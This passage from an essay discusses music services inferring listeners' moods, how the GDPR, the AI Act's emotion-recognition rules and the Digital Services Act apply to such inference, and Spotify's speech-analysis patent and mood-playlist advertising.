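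Users could also make choices in advance. On a good day, the listener might set autoplay to shift towards warmer songs after four sad ones, or to stop at midnight. This gives her some influence, while she is calm, over the evenings when she is least likely to judge calmly, without anyone else deciding for her. She should still be able to cancel the setting at any time, because she chose it before this break-up and may have been wrong about what she would need.

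### What EU law covers

Three EU laws bear on mood inference, and they treat similar systems very differently.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives special protection to data about health, including mental health. A company can use such data only under a few exceptions, and the realistic one for a music service is the user's explicit consent. A score for how likely someone is to be depressed is almost certainly health data, though a list of songs is not obviously so. In rulings in 2022 and 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that this kind of protection extends to sensitive facts that data reveal indirectly. The court also held that it applies whether or not the information is correct, so even a mistaken score would be protected.

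This makes it very difficult to flag listeners without telling them, since a service cannot get explicit consent to something it keeps secret. The law is less clear about an estimate that someone is merely sad tonight, and no court seems to have ruled on listening logs.

The GDPR may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed on a position on simplifying data protection rules. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. Negotiations were still ahead, so the present rules apply for now.

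The AI Act has rules specifically for emotion recognition. Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the definition covers AI systems that identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret "emotions" broadly and include a smartwatch "mood monitor" among their examples, even though the Act's final text omits the terms "states of mind" and "psychological states" that appeared in earlier drafts.

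The requirement for biometric data excludes far more. Under the Act, biometric data come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The draft guidelines count the way a person types, but not the content of what they type. Applied to a music service, their examples suggest the following:

| What the service infers emotion from | Emotion recognition under the AI Act? |
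|---|---|
| Songs played, finished and skipped | Probably not |
| The words of a search or prompt | No |
| The tone of a spoken request | Yes |
| Heart rate from a watch | Yes |
| A photo of the user's face | Yes |

The answer for listening logs is only "probably" because the draft lists "click patterns" among behavioural biometrics. In context, this seems to mean the rhythm and pressure of someone's movements. A skip in a log records a decision about a song, which is closer to the content of a message than to the way someone types it. The answer would be different for a service that analysed how fast or hard a listener tapped the skip button.

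Most mood-aware recommenders therefore seem to fall outside the definition, since they infer mood from behaviour, context and past interactions, as Hasan and Bunescu describe. Ifländer and colleagues seem right to criticise the Act for leaving recommenders largely uncovered. The draft guidelines justify strict treatment partly on the grounds that emotion recognition is unreliable, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, but inferring sadness from songs is at least as unreliable.

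If a system does fall under the definition of emotion recognition, anyone using it must tell people about it no later than when they first encounter it. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* gives a wearable that infers mood as an example. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) accompany these duties, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

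The EU AI Act also treats emotion recognition as high-risk in most settings. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the Act bans it only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. Under a provisional agreement described in Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), the stricter requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027.

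The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. They may not target advertisements using profiles based on sensitive data such as health. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, and assess serious risks to users' mental well-being.

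These duties may apply to music only in part. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores information at its users' request and makes it available to the public. Videos that people upload to YouTube clearly fit. A catalogue that a streaming service licenses from record labels fits much less well, although podcasts and public playlists on the same service might qualify. In 2023 the Commission designated the first very large platforms, which included YouTube, TikTok and Instagram but not Spotify.

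Turning off profiling might not help the break-up listener much, because a recommender that ignored her history could still follow each ballad with the song most similar to it.

### What services have said

Music services have shown interest in inferring users' moods, but have published little about whether they do it. In January 2021, Spotify received a US patent on using recordings of a user's speech and background noise to choose content. The software could estimate the speaker's emotional state, gender, age and accent, and base recommendations on them. The digital rights group Access Now asked Spotify to abandon the idea. Spotify replied that it had never used the technology in its products and had no plans to.

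A company can patent an idea without using it, and there is no good reason to disbelieve this reply. If Spotify introduced such a system in the EU, the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition would now apply, because the system would analyze people's voices.

Spotify has also sold advertising by the type of playlist people are listening to, including those for particular moods and activities. It does not need to estimate anyone's feelings to do this. An advertiser who buys space on a playlist of break-up songs will still reach a lot of people who have just been through a break-up.

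Spotify's reply to Access Now was about the speech patent. It did not rule out estimating mood from what people play.
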